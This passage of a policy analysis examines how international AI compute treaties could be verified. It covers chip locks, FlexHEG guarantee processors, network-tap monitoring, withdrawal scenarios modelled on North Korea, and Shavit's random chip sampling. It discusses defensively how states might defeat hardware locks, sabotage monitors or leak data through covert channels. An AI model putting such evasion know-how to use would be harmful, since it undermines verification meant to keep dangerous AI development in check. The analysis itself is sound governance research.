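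Iklé's question adds a term to the condition for deterrence. That condition assumed that discovery always brings the loss C. If the others impose the loss only with probability r, and the state keeps its gain G when caught, then cheating does not pay when

prC > G,

where p is the chance of detection. Better hardware can raise p, but it does nothing for r. In Iran's case p was effectively 1, so everything depended on the response.

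Under this formula, a modest penalty that a government would probably impose deters better than a severe one it probably wouldn't. Suppose p is 95%. If the others have only a 5% chance of imposing a penalty worth ten times the gain, the expected penalty is less than half the gain. If they have a 90% chance of imposing one worth 1.5 times the gain, the expected penalty is about 1.3 times the gain, which is enough to deter.

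According to the Congressional Research Service, a country can respond to a treaty violation by asking for an explanation, demanding a correction, adjusting its own forces to offset the violation or, in the extreme, abandoning the treaty. A compute treaty could set out some responses in advance. An unresolved alarm might trigger monthly inspections at the site, and a proven breach might entitle the other parties to exceed the limit by the same amount of computation. But a country that joined the treaty out of fear of dangerous AI would add to the danger by exceeding the limit.

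Withholding future benefits can work, though slowly. The United States refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the Krasnoyarsk radar was standing, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle it. A six-year delay was tolerable for an unfinished radar, but a country that secretly trained an AI model could benefit from it within weeks.

Harack and colleagues leave most forms of enforcement, including sanctions and war, outside their study. This reasonably limits an already long report, but it leaves open the premise that most needs support, which is that governments would act on a breach. A state that doubts its partners would act might prefer chips that stop working when somebody breaks the rules. Those chips would need much stronger protection than a seal, and each side would have to trust that its rival could not switch them off at will.

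## Hardware that rival states can both trust

A chip that enforces an export ban has to be trusted only by the exporting government, but one that verifies a treaty has to be trusted by at least two governments, each of which suspects the other of trying to corrupt it. Consent helps the verifier, because a party that wants to hide its cheating is easier to deter. But a treaty partner also makes demands that a smuggler doesn't. A state with 100,000 H100s will insist on studying the device in its own laboratories before installing it, and it has to be sure that the device won't be used against it.

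### What consent adds

Secrecy is a common defence in hardware security, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. An exporter can rely on it because a smuggler has to work out how a lock functions from the chips it has managed to buy. Treaty members will already know how the lock works, since no government would accept a rival's hardware without seeing the design. Aarne and Petrie see little use for secrecy in a treaty because these members would be the main attackers. They would publish the details so that independent researchers could look for flaws.

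A treaty party can also practice attacks on copies of the equipment. If it helped design or make the original, it may have planted a weakness.

The inspected state has fears too, because the verifier's device would sit beside its most valuable AI models, its companies' training data and their customers' messages. A hidden function could copy some of this to the rival or stop all 100,000 chips at the start of a crisis. In an export control, by contrast, the power to stop a chip may be the mechanism's purpose, and the exporter doesn't need the buyer's approval.

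Aarne and Petrie draw this contrast while discussing how to keep AI chips from malicious users. Hardware that enforces unilateral export controls, they write, "need not be internationally trustworthy", although openness about what it does would probably help trade. China's complaints about the H20 support the point about trade. They also discuss chip owners in third countries who want to prove that they are meeting their licence conditions, and a possible agreement, similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would jointly restrict sales to outsiders. International trust would be more useful there, because several governments would depend on the same mechanism.

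Their remark concerns whether other governments believe the mechanism works as claimed, and doesn't imply that an export lock can be weak. Even if only Washington trusts the lock, it must withstand a buyer who attacks it openly. A treaty monitor may be easier to break, but it has to satisfy both sides that it contains no tricks.

### Equipment for nuclear inspections

Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a container holds one. Radiation measurements could confirm this, but detailed measurements would also reveal how the warhead is built. The two sides therefore need an instrument that measures the radiation and reports only yes or no.

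Specialists call the inspector's check that the instrument gives true answers "authentication", and the host's check that it is safe to use and leaks no secrets "certification". The two conflict in practice, because the inspector has to worry that the host has altered an instrument left in its keeping, but if the inspector takes the instrument home to check it, the host has to worry about what it has stored.

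Cankaya describes two instruments designed for rival states to both trust. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect completely. TRIS uses custom hardware that only analyzes a compressed radiation spectrum. Cankaya writes that after three decades of work, researchers have not produced mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. He quotes a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

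Cankaya uses this history to argue against mutually trusted AI hardware, so he has a reason to stress the failures. But his two examples fit the verdict, because both instruments keep the task very small. A warhead doesn't change during an inspection, and the instrument can finish in one supervised session. A compute monitor's task is much larger, because it would have to follow changing software for years inside the host's building.

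### FlexHEG's answer: an open device

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) start from the difficulty of finding an inspector whom all the major powers would trust with their AI secrets. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they propose using the FlexHEG, the auditable processor in a protective enclosure, instead. In their design, this "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can observe the data and instructions passing in either direction, and signs receipts for the work the chip has done. Processors on thousands of chips can then combine their receipts into one statement, for instance that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and keep everything else private.

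Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rivals can accept it. The guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than the AI chip, so its design could be published without revealing the AI chip's secrets. Auditors could compare the published design with detailed scans of randomly chosen processors. The enclosure would have to resist tampering even by a state. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the circuits that respond to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. This would remove one means of sabotage, but a compromised processor in the chip's data path could still block the data.

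An open design can still contain a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency had weakened two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The suspicion about DES lasted for years because nobody had explained why the agency changed some of its tables. Cryptographers later learned that the changes had strengthened DES against a form of attack that was secret at the time. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have engineers from rival states justify every design decision to one another. They think the enclosure in particular may need a new joint design, because mathematical proofs of correctness help less with physical defences than with software.

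States that can't cooperate this closely could each supply a processor and have the device compare the results. The number of processors and the rule for settling disagreements determine what a dishonest maker can do.

| Arrangement | Can one dishonest maker forge a report? | Can one dishonest maker stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | Yes | Yes |
| Two processors that must agree | No | Yes |
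| Three processors, majority decides | Only with a second maker's help | Only with a second maker's help |

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using processors from several makers may increase the risk of sabotage. With two processors, each rival can shut down the other's chips. A majority vote among three processors removes that power but lets the third maker decide every dispute between the rivals, so both must believe it is neutral.

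The part that compares the processors also needs protection that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give both a reason to make them strong. They reject the same exchange for guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

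### Watching the factory

A sound design gives no protection if the factory doesn't follow it. Aarne and Petrie propose placing representatives of each bloc in the factories, locking manufacturing equipment to the approved design, and sending finished processors to randomly assigned test centres. Customers would also receive random assortments of devices, so an attacker who had corrupted one batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

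About one device in 1,000 would undergo much more thorough testing, including detailed imaging of at least some of the chips. If a batch contains 1,000 altered devices, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one. If it contains 8,000, enough for a year-long run of 10²⁶ operations, the chance is more than 99.9%. The sample from a batch of 100,000 devices would be 100. Even if testing destroyed every sampled device and its $30,000 chip, the lost chips would cost $3 million, or 0.1% of the total value of the chips in the batch.

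These chances assume that the tests recognise an altered device. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, and the sabotage was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. If the tests recognised only one altered device in ten, the chance of discovering the 8,000 would fall to 55%. Sampling more devices would not expose a flaw in the approved design, because every device would match that design.

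David Dalrymple, who conceived the FlexHEG, originally imagined a device with no software bugs that nobody could physically tamper with. It would enforce agreed rules by itself, and no authority would need to know where it was. Petrie and colleagues judge this infeasible, at least for early versions. They find it implausible that anyone could justify so much trust in a technology before people had used it widely. They therefore expect that inspectors will have to examine the devices occasionally, which requires a register of who owns them and where they are.

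Software updates are a further problem, because a state might accept today's rules but fear that a later update will add surveillance or an off-switch. Preventing this would require a permanent layer of firmware that could recognise any forbidden update, and somebody would have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to apply the definition. Petrie and colleagues doubt this will be possible soon. They think the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's idea is probably to use the devices mainly for verification and not force updates on their owners.

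### The low-trust alternative

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. Version 0.2 of his working draft, dated 23 June 2026, instead lets each side rely on its own equipment and arranges for the two sets to check each other. It works like this:

1. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. A simple device called a network tap receives the copy.
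2. The tap converts each bundle of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the traffic changes but doesn't reveal its content. It signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier.
3. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy, which shows whether the tap is sending anything else. It keeps the original traffic and a list of what each part was.
4. At any later time, the verifier can choose some of the hashes at random and demand the traffic behind them. This challenge arrives over a one-way link, so no secrets can leave by the same route.
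5. The prover feeds the requested traffic into a small, isolated group of computers on its own site. These check that it matches the hashes, repeat the AI computation and judge whether the rules allowed it.
6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a very short result goes to both sides.

A prover fails the challenge if it cannot produce traffic that matches a hash. If the repeated computation gives a different result, or the computers' results differ from one another, the alarm is ambiguous and the parties need to investigate it.

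The isolated group contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set comes from a different supply chain. A result leaves the room only if every set produces it, so neither rival has to trust the other's machines. The machines the verifier trusts also process the prover's secrets, so they must stay on the prover's site.

Repeating a large AI computation requires powerful chips, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. Cankaya proposes that a small, trusted device give the work to an untrusted AI chip without revealing the prover's claimed answer, so that a corrupted chip can't just return it. The two results must match exactly, so the prover has to record details that affect rounding, such as how many requests the original chip processed together.

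The verifier's equipment might still hide stolen data in the timing or colour of its light signals. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts the outgoing signal from light to electricity and back, using its own timing. The verifier receives a copy of the new signal to check that the prover hasn't changed the message.

Both sides still have to trust the optical splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, but these contain no software or digital logic. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If examining a part properly would destroy it, the two sides can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

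Cankaya has three main objections to a mutually trusted chip. The first is that it could be sabotaged in ways that even a microscope may miss. The second is that securing a supply chain well enough for a single country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure, whereas he wants a system that states could install within weeks or months. The third is the nuclear record. He also wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

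Harack and colleagues describe a similar division of work between narrow-purpose devices in ordinary data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre for private computations. One shared centre would be easier to guard than many evaluation rooms, but states would have to send it encrypted secrets. Under Cankaya's main plan, the secrets stay on site, which leaves more rooms to protect.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the rooms. They let the prover show that it carried out a computation as claimed without revealing the data, so the verifier's machines would not need to handle secrets. Proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, took about 800 seconds on a single chip, but the verifier needs proofs only for a random sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000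 such proofs a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests had broken the rules. Because that fleet would handle 17 billion requests a day, nearly five million forbidden requests a day could still go unnoticed.

### From the chip to the building

Cankaya's design lowers the security standard that the AI chip must meet. The treaty state could keep its H100s as they are, with no new enclosures or secret keys. If each group of servers contained 400 chips, 250 monitored groups would cover all 100,000. Even with several devices at each tap and many cables per group, far fewer parts would need close protection than if every chip had its own enclosure.

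Isolation can also enforce a training limit without secure chips. At the rate assumed earlier, 400 H100s would need nearly 20 years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations. To finish sooner, they would have to exchange data with other groups through the taps. Small groups work well for chips that answer users' requests, but large training runs that the treaty allows need many more chips behind one boundary. A group of 50,000 could reach the limit in 58 days, so the verifier would have to check what the chips were computing. Cankaya expects that monitoring such large groups may require taps on much faster internal cables.

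The boundary works only if data can't get around it. Cankaya worries most about radio signals and power lines, which a cheat might use to communicate with supposedly isolated servers. He thinks keeping hidden communication below a few kilobits a second is far more achievable than stopping it completely. At one kilobit a second, copying a one-terabyte model out of the building would take about 250 years. The same leak could carry nearly two million words of text a day. That would be useless for sharing a large training run but plenty for a secret team using a forbidden model.

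The prover can tolerate much less leakage in the other direction. The verifier's computer could send one bit of information to the outside by deliberately failing. With one possible failure a week, revealing a 256-bit encryption key this way would take almost five years, or less if the exact timing also carried information. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter, and wants the parties to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. The evaluation room can be small, perhaps three server racks, so the state can guard it far more strictly than the rest of the data centre.

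Using several sets of computers also helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose that each of three sets has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The chance that all three are vulnerable is 1 in 1,000 if the flaws are independent, but 1 in 10 if any flaw would be in code that all three share. Different manufacturers might still buy chips from the same factory or copy the same open-source program, so the parties would have to check where each computer's chips and code came from.

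Sabotage is less of a danger with a splitter than with a FlexHEG, because the splitter keeps passing light even if the tap behind it fails. But Cankaya also wants devices that remove hidden signals from ordinary traffic. That traffic has to pass through them, so a fault in one could cut off a group of servers.

Much of the security therefore depends on the building. Somebody has to watch the cables, doors and maintenance staff, and inspect the site during construction. In 1985, the United States halted work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding listening devices that Soviet contractors had built into the structure. Both sides would have similar opportunities in a data centre. Cankaya has yet to work out how the parties would safely install the taps or supply power to the evaluation room.

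Guarding a building can still be easier than securing a chip. Guards can see an open door, but detecting altered dopants takes a laboratory, and often even a laboratory can't do it. Governments also have long experience of protecting buildings that hold secrets. The cost depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. If a site has ten guard posts and each side keeps one person at every post around the clock, it needs 84 people working 40-hour weeks. That is cheap compared with $3 billion of hardware if all 100,000 chips are at one site. If the chips are spread over 100 such sites, guarding them takes 8,400 people, and secure enclosures on the chips begin to look more attractive.

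The two approaches have more in common than Cankaya's rejection of trusted chips suggests. Petrie and colleagues also expect inspections, and they accept that simpler methods may make FlexHEGs unnecessary if states trust each other enough. Cankaya's approach still needs secure processors, but only the side that relies on each one has to trust it. Nobody has yet shown that either system works against a state. Both leave a gap for secret data centres, which would have no taps and might use chips without guarantee processors, so a treaty would need to track chips under either approach.

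Cankaya's approach is the better choice for a treaty that has to start soon, because it works with existing chips and avoids the hardest problem in nuclear arms control. It relaxes how secure the chip must be only where the owner lets in the other side's equipment and people, which a smuggler has no reason to do.

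## When a party openly leaves the agreement

A state that lets foreign inspectors and their equipment into its data centres can also expel them. Once it announces that it is leaving the treaty, it no longer has any reason to fear detection. Any mechanism meant to keep restraining its chips must then work against an open adversary, as an export control must. This adversary has a state's laboratories and budget, and as a former treaty partner it already knows the mechanism's design.

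### North Korea, 2002–2003

Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of new power reactors. The IAEA monitored the freeze. About 8,000 spent fuel rods containing plutonium lay under seal in a pool. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that cameras monitored the rods around the clock and two inspectors lived at the site.

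In October 2002, the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. On 12 December, North Korea announced that it would restart its facilities. IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei replied the same day that removing seals or cameras would itself breach North Korea's safeguards agreement, according to an agency report to its board.

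Over four days from 21 December 2002, North Korea broke most of the seals at three facilities, the IAEA (2002) announced. The IAEA later recounted that inspectors watched officials cover the cameras and turn them to the wall, but took away the recordings from all 15. On 10 January 2003, North Korea said that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and RFE/RL (2003) quoted its claim to "total freedom from the binding force" of the safeguards agreement. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day, arguing that it had already served nearly all of the notice period in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal.

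The world knew within days what North Korea had done and that it was deliberate. But experts thought North Korea could extract the plutonium within weeks, and governments took much longer to respond. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that the agency's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003 and that the Council expressed "concern" in April. The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea reported a nuclear test.

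The other governments also could no longer track the fuel rods. In October 2003, North Korea said it had finished extracting the plutonium from them, and US Secretary of State Colin Powell replied that the United States had no evidence of this (PBS NewsHour, *North Korea Says Fuel Rods Processed for Nuclear Bombs*, 2003). More than two years later, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Squassoni, 2006) still said only that North Korea might have done so, which would have given it enough plutonium for six to eight weapons.

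The seals and cameras had helped to verify North Korea's eight-year freeze, but they could not slow the country down once it no longer cared about being detected. Unlike a fuel rod, which cannot be built to resist reprocessing by its owner, a chip can at least in principle be built to stop computing.

### What happens to the chips

Suppose the departing state has a million AI chips. If their hardware only reports, the state can disconnect the reporting equipment and carry on computing. The hardware therefore only has to produce true reports until the state withdraws, and the other parties need copies outside the country, like the tapes from Yongbyon. The other parties would then know roughly how much computing power the state has and what it had done with it. Their own chips would also be unrestricted, so they could respond immediately.

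Chips that need an operating licence stop when it lapses, provided the lock can survive an open attack on every chip the state owns, with no inspectors present. Licences issued by the state's own government may restrain smugglers and rogue companies, but not the government itself. A rival or an international body can refuse to renew the licences it issues, but the chips keep running until the current ones expire. At the rate assumed earlier, a million chips perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days, so even a one-week licence leaves time for two forbidden training runs. The chips would also need a built-in rule that blocks such runs while the licence is valid.

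Several governments could share control of the rules that chips enforce. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that follow a common set of rules and accept changes only when enough governments have signed them. A state that quit couldn't rewrite the rules on its own chips. If it had the factories, it could make new chips without the mechanism, but this would take time and give the others a chance to react. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, so owners would have to install the next one.

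This design has to withstand the same physical attacks as a licence, as well as the theft of other governments' signing keys. The number of signatures it requires also determines who has power after a withdrawal. The table shows the case where five governments hold keys and one leaves.

| Signatures required | Can the departing state free its own chips? | Can the other four change the rules on theirs? |
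|---|---|---|
| Any one | Yes | Yes |
| Any three | Only with two others | Yes, if three of them agree |
| All five | Only with all four others | Only with the departing state |

Requiring only one government's signature protects every government from being shut out but doesn't restrain one that leaves. Requiring all five signatures binds a departing state firmly but also lets it block the others. If it has secretly found a way around the lock, it can refuse to sign the next version, and its rivals' chips will shut down. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring every signature for new rules but only a majority to extend the old ones. The rivals' chips would then keep working, but under restrictions that the departing state had escaped.

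Requiring three signatures out of five would avoid this, but any three governments could then impose rules on the other two, so Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto.

A related proposal would require several governments to approve each large training run before it starts. In April 2026, Ansari rated it speculative and found no prototype. One unsolved problem was what should happen when one of the governments doesn't respond, as a government that has just quit probably wouldn't.

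### How long a lock would hold

Physical locks can delay a state even if they can't stop it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technician needs 8 hours to alter one chip, and that the state employs 5,000 technicians who each work 2,000 hours a year. Altering a million chips would take 8 million hours, and the technicians work 10 million hours a year, so they would finish in about ten months.

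The first forbidden training run would come much sooner. The technicians would unlock about 3,400 chips a day. If each chip could join the run as soon as it was unlocked, the state would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 41 days. That is still much longer than the three days it would need if its chips had no lock.

Petrie and Aarne list the factors that decide whether such an operation can grow to this size, including the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost per chip. If half of all attempts destroyed the chip, the state would have 500,000 working chips, and its first run would take about 58 days. If the state had only 500 sets of the necessary equipment, it would need about 22 months to free all the chips, even with the equipment running day and night.

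The cost of altering chips one by one depends on how much work each chip takes. If each took 8 hours at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $800, less than 3% of the price of a $30,000 chip. Secrecy would make the work far more expensive, but a state that has openly quit the agreement can do it on an assembly line. Ansari's claim that altering chips individually is too expensive even for a state is therefore more likely to hold for one that is still pretending to comply.

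A software flaw would remove most of the delay, perhaps freeing all million chips in a few days. Aarne and Petrie find it hard to rule out such a flaw in a FlexHEG. The state could look for one before leaving the agreement, using a few chips that inspectors would probably never sample. A government that relies on the ten-month figure is therefore assuming that nobody has found such a flaw.

Delay matters more with chips than with plutonium, because chips become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of AI chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch. A ten-month delay would deprive the state of between a fifth and a third of that period.

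### The case for a lock that outlasts consent

The other parties can use a delay to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare their own defences. A lock may also discourage a state from leaving, since the state would gain less in the first weeks. If the hardware can only report and not lock, one withdrawal could set off a sudden race, because every party would have large numbers of unrestrained chips ready to use.

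Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable. Their model values the agreement at 1 for each of two rivals and winning an AI race at W. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If it doesn't, the first side to break out wins with probability q. Losing the race counts as zero, and so does a catastrophe. Breaking out does not pay when

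W(1 − d)q < 1.

If W is 1.5 and d is 10%, breaking out is worthwhile only if q is above 74%. With hardware that only reports, both sides can start racing at almost the same time, so q should be close to 50%. But if one side can unlock its chips while its rival's are still locked, q might be 90%, and breaking out would be worthwhile. The lock would have made the agreement less stable by restraining only the side that complied.

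The result depends heavily on W. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, q must be below 56%, which leaves little margin even for a reporting system. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a global catastrophe, which makes racing more tempting than their model implies. They see one situation that would favour locks, in which a few hours of unrestricted computing could give a state a decisive advantage, but in April 2025 they did not find this particularly plausible.

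### Why states might refuse to sign

The Non-Proliferation Treaty describes withdrawal as a right each state has "in exercising its national sovereignty". A permanent lock would take away much of that right, since a government could leave the treaty but not recover full use of its own computers. Nuclear inspections offer no precedent for such a lock because, as Ansari points out, the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot remotely disable a nuclear plant. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept anyone else having such power over them.

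States would fear sabotage as well as a sudden shutdown. Petrie and Aarne warn that a hidden function could introduce small errors that spoil a state's work without revealing the cause, and they compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges. A stronger lock makes this problem worse. If a state can remove a lock in a few days, a rival can't use it to cripple the state for long, but a lock that withstands thousands of experts would leave the state helpless if a rival misused it. The security that makes enforcement effective after a party withdraws is therefore also a reason not to sign.

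Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the damage by always allowing small computations, and perhaps models that the parties have already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model after its government leaves the agreement. They consider this very difficult to build into early versions. It would also do little to reassure a government that fears losing the ability to develop new models.

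A temporary lock might be easier to accept. Aarne and Petrie mention that chip owners could make binding promises for a limited time, and a treaty could use this idea to enforce a notice period. The chips would stay locked for, say, 90 days after a state announced its withdrawal, and then be released. This would prevent a departure on one day's notice, like North Korea's, while preserving the right to withdraw.

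It would also give engineers a definite target. With the same 5,000 technicians, altering each chip would have to take about 38 hours instead of 8 to keep the state from reaching 10²⁶ operations within those 90 days. The lock would still need protection against software attacks, but its physical part would only have to be slow to defeat. Rivals would have to trust that the release worked and that nobody could trigger the lock without a withdrawal.

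### Leaving the response to governments

The alternative is to use hardware only to raise an alarm and leave the response to governments. This avoids giving rivals an off-switch, and the parties could start with equipment that exists or nearly exists. If a state left, the remaining parties could stop selling it chips and spare parts, impose sanctions, or resume the work the treaty had forbidden. Resuming that work would be the fastest response, but it would restart the race.

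North Korea's case is a warning about relying on this approach, though it is not a close match. The United States and its allies had few good ways to force North Korea to stop, because its artillery could reach Seoul and it had little trade to cut off. A state with a million AI chips would probably have more to lose from sanctions, but it would also be powerful enough to retaliate. Governments would have to answer Iklé's question of what to do after detection, perhaps within days.

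For a first agreement, hardware that reports on chip use and a response agreed in advance look more realistic than a permanent lock. States could sign such an agreement without giving rivals control of their computers, and it wouldn't keep the loyal parties restrained after another had escaped the limits. A temporary lock would be worth adding if the parties came to trust that it would be released and needed more time to respond.

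More time would help only if governments used it. In October 2003, ten months after North Korea cut the first seals, the Security Council had still done no more than express concern.

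## Which setting each proposal assumes

Mechanisms designed for one setting often appear in proposals for the other. Petrie designed offline licensing to enforce export controls. Under this scheme, a chip stops working unless someone renews its permission to run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, three of which include offline licensing. The level of security in a proposal makes sense only for the kind of chip holder its designer had in mind.

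The table compares the main proposals, including three treaty proposals not yet discussed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking large training runs by inspecting a random sample of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Cankaya's design. An asterisk marks an entry that is not stated in the proposal but seems to follow from its design.

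| Proposal | Stated purpose | Assumed holder | Inspection rights | Consequence of tampering | Security demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Export controls first, other uses later | Anyone from a careless company to an open adversary | Depend on the setting | Operating licence may lapse* | Tamper evidence where inspectors can visit, more elsewhere |
| Petrie, offline licensing | Export controls | Smugglers | Only at the declared data centre* | Licences stop* | Attacks must be expensive and hard to repeat |
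| Petrie, embedded off-switches | Control over the use of AI chips | A secret project with $1 billion, ideally also a state | None needed* | The chip should stop | Resistance to open attack |
| Chip Security Act, March 2026 text | Export controls | Licensed buyers and resellers* | Periodic audits are one option | Report to the Commerce Department* | No fixed level* |
| FlexHEG | Domestic rules, treaties and export conditions | Companies and states | Occasional inspections | A disabled chip or lasting evidence | From making cheating unprofitable to resisting a state |
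| Cankaya | Treaty | A state acting with its companies | Access to monitored sites | Alarm and investigation | Little on the AI chip, much around it |
| Shavit | Domestic rules and treaties | A covert company or state | Random samples of chips | Evidence against the holder | Tampering must show on inspection |
| Baker and colleagues | International agreements | States trying to hide violations | Random inspections of chips | Possibly a breach in itself* | Tamper evidence, or tamper-proofing if nobody inspects |
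| Harack and colleagues | International agreements | Rival states | Frequent at first, then random or on challenge | Mostly left to governments | Overlapping sensors, so that one can fail* |
| Scher and Thiergart | International agreements | Well-resourced states | Access to declared sites | Left to the agreement* | Inspectors can make up for weak chips |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI's draft) | A halt to the development of superintelligence | States that distrust one another | Continuous access to monitored sites | Inspectors have the chips switched off* | Little from the chip at first* |
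| Ansari | Regulation and treaties in general | Companies, non-state groups and states | Assumed for states* | Evidence for inspectors | Tamper evidence against states |

Proposals that give inspectors good access mostly require less of the chip. The Chip Security Act requires little of the chip even though it guarantees inspectors little access. This can work only with buyers who want to stay in business.

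### Shavit's random samples

Shavit's proposal, the earliest of the treaty designs in the table, relies on the fact that a chip taking part in a training run holds a piece of the model in its memory. This piece consists of "weights", the numbers that training adjusts. The scheme has four parts:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware copies the weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
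2. The owner also keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners, read the hashes and ask for the transcripts that explain them.
4. Computers that both sides trust repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript is genuine, and then check whether the run broke any rules.

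The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy.

Shavit explicitly assumes a covert adversary, a term he takes from Aumann and Lindell. He accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, so he has inspectors also examine each sampled chip for damage. He argues that most attacks on hardware leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide. That is optimistic given the Los Alamos tests, although repairing a chip is presumably harder than reclosing a seal. Owners who don't want foreign inspectors in their buildings could send the sampled chips to a neutral site.

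The number of inspections can be surprisingly small. Suppose that a forbidden run uses a share q of the chips, and that each of those chips has a probability w of holding an incriminating copy. Then s random inspections all miss with probability (1 − qw)ˢ. To detect the run with probability P, inspectors need

s = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − qw).

For a state with 100,000 H100s, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations spread over a year would occupy about 4% of the chips at the peak speed that Shavit assumes. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of making at least one in a month. With these values (q = 0.04 and w = 0.95), inspectors need to examine about 60 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. Copies made before a run passes the limit aren't evidence of a violation, so the guarantee strictly holds only for runs of twice the limit, but inspectors can make up for this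 by halving the limit they test for.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, detecting any run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips, which would double the estimate if everything else stayed the same.

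Shavit's scheme needs a way to show that a transcript is genuine, but nobody has a provably secure one yet, and researchers have already fooled earlier methods. The owner must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face, which gives the verifier an advantage. The firmware also can't reliably distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips until it can.

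Shavit's scheme "requires continuous participation and consent by the Prover", and he treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. A smuggler can refuse to cooperate without consequence. Shavit sees a use for the scheme in export policy, but that use also depends on consent. Washington might relax its controls if the United States and China agreed on acceptable uses for restricted chips and could check how the chips were used.

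### Six ways to check, four things to check

Baker and colleagues, writing mainly from RAND, set out to make verification work against states determined to hide their violations. A verifier has to establish four things about large-scale computing:

- The work that a state declares is the work its chips did.
- That work complies with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other work.
- The state has no undeclared data centres.

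The six "layers" are security features in the chip, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four points alone, so the whole system need not fail if one layer does.

Failing to cover one of the four points is more serious, because a state that cheats will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If the verifier has a 90% chance of detecting a false declaration, forbidden work or hidden work at a declared site, but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, a state that builds one faces a 20% chance of detection, however good the other checks are.

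For the layer inside the chip, Baker and colleagues require secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. It must be at least tamper-evident, and unless it is also tamper-proof, random inspections must accompany it. This is the clearest statement in any of the treaty proposals that inspections and tamper-proofing can substitute for each other.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips meet even the lower standard. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices avoid this problem, since states can choose them for security rather than speed and add them to existing chips. But a cheat will probably be able to circumvent both kinds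 of technology until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though their effectiveness depends on how many people a cheat needs and how loyal they are.

Tamper-proofing matters in this scheme mainly because of undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues consider chips that block forbidden work wherever they are. If these chips really were tamper-proof, a secret stock of them would be useless for breaking the rules. The alternative is to track chips from factory to destruction, which does not require them to be tamper-proof.

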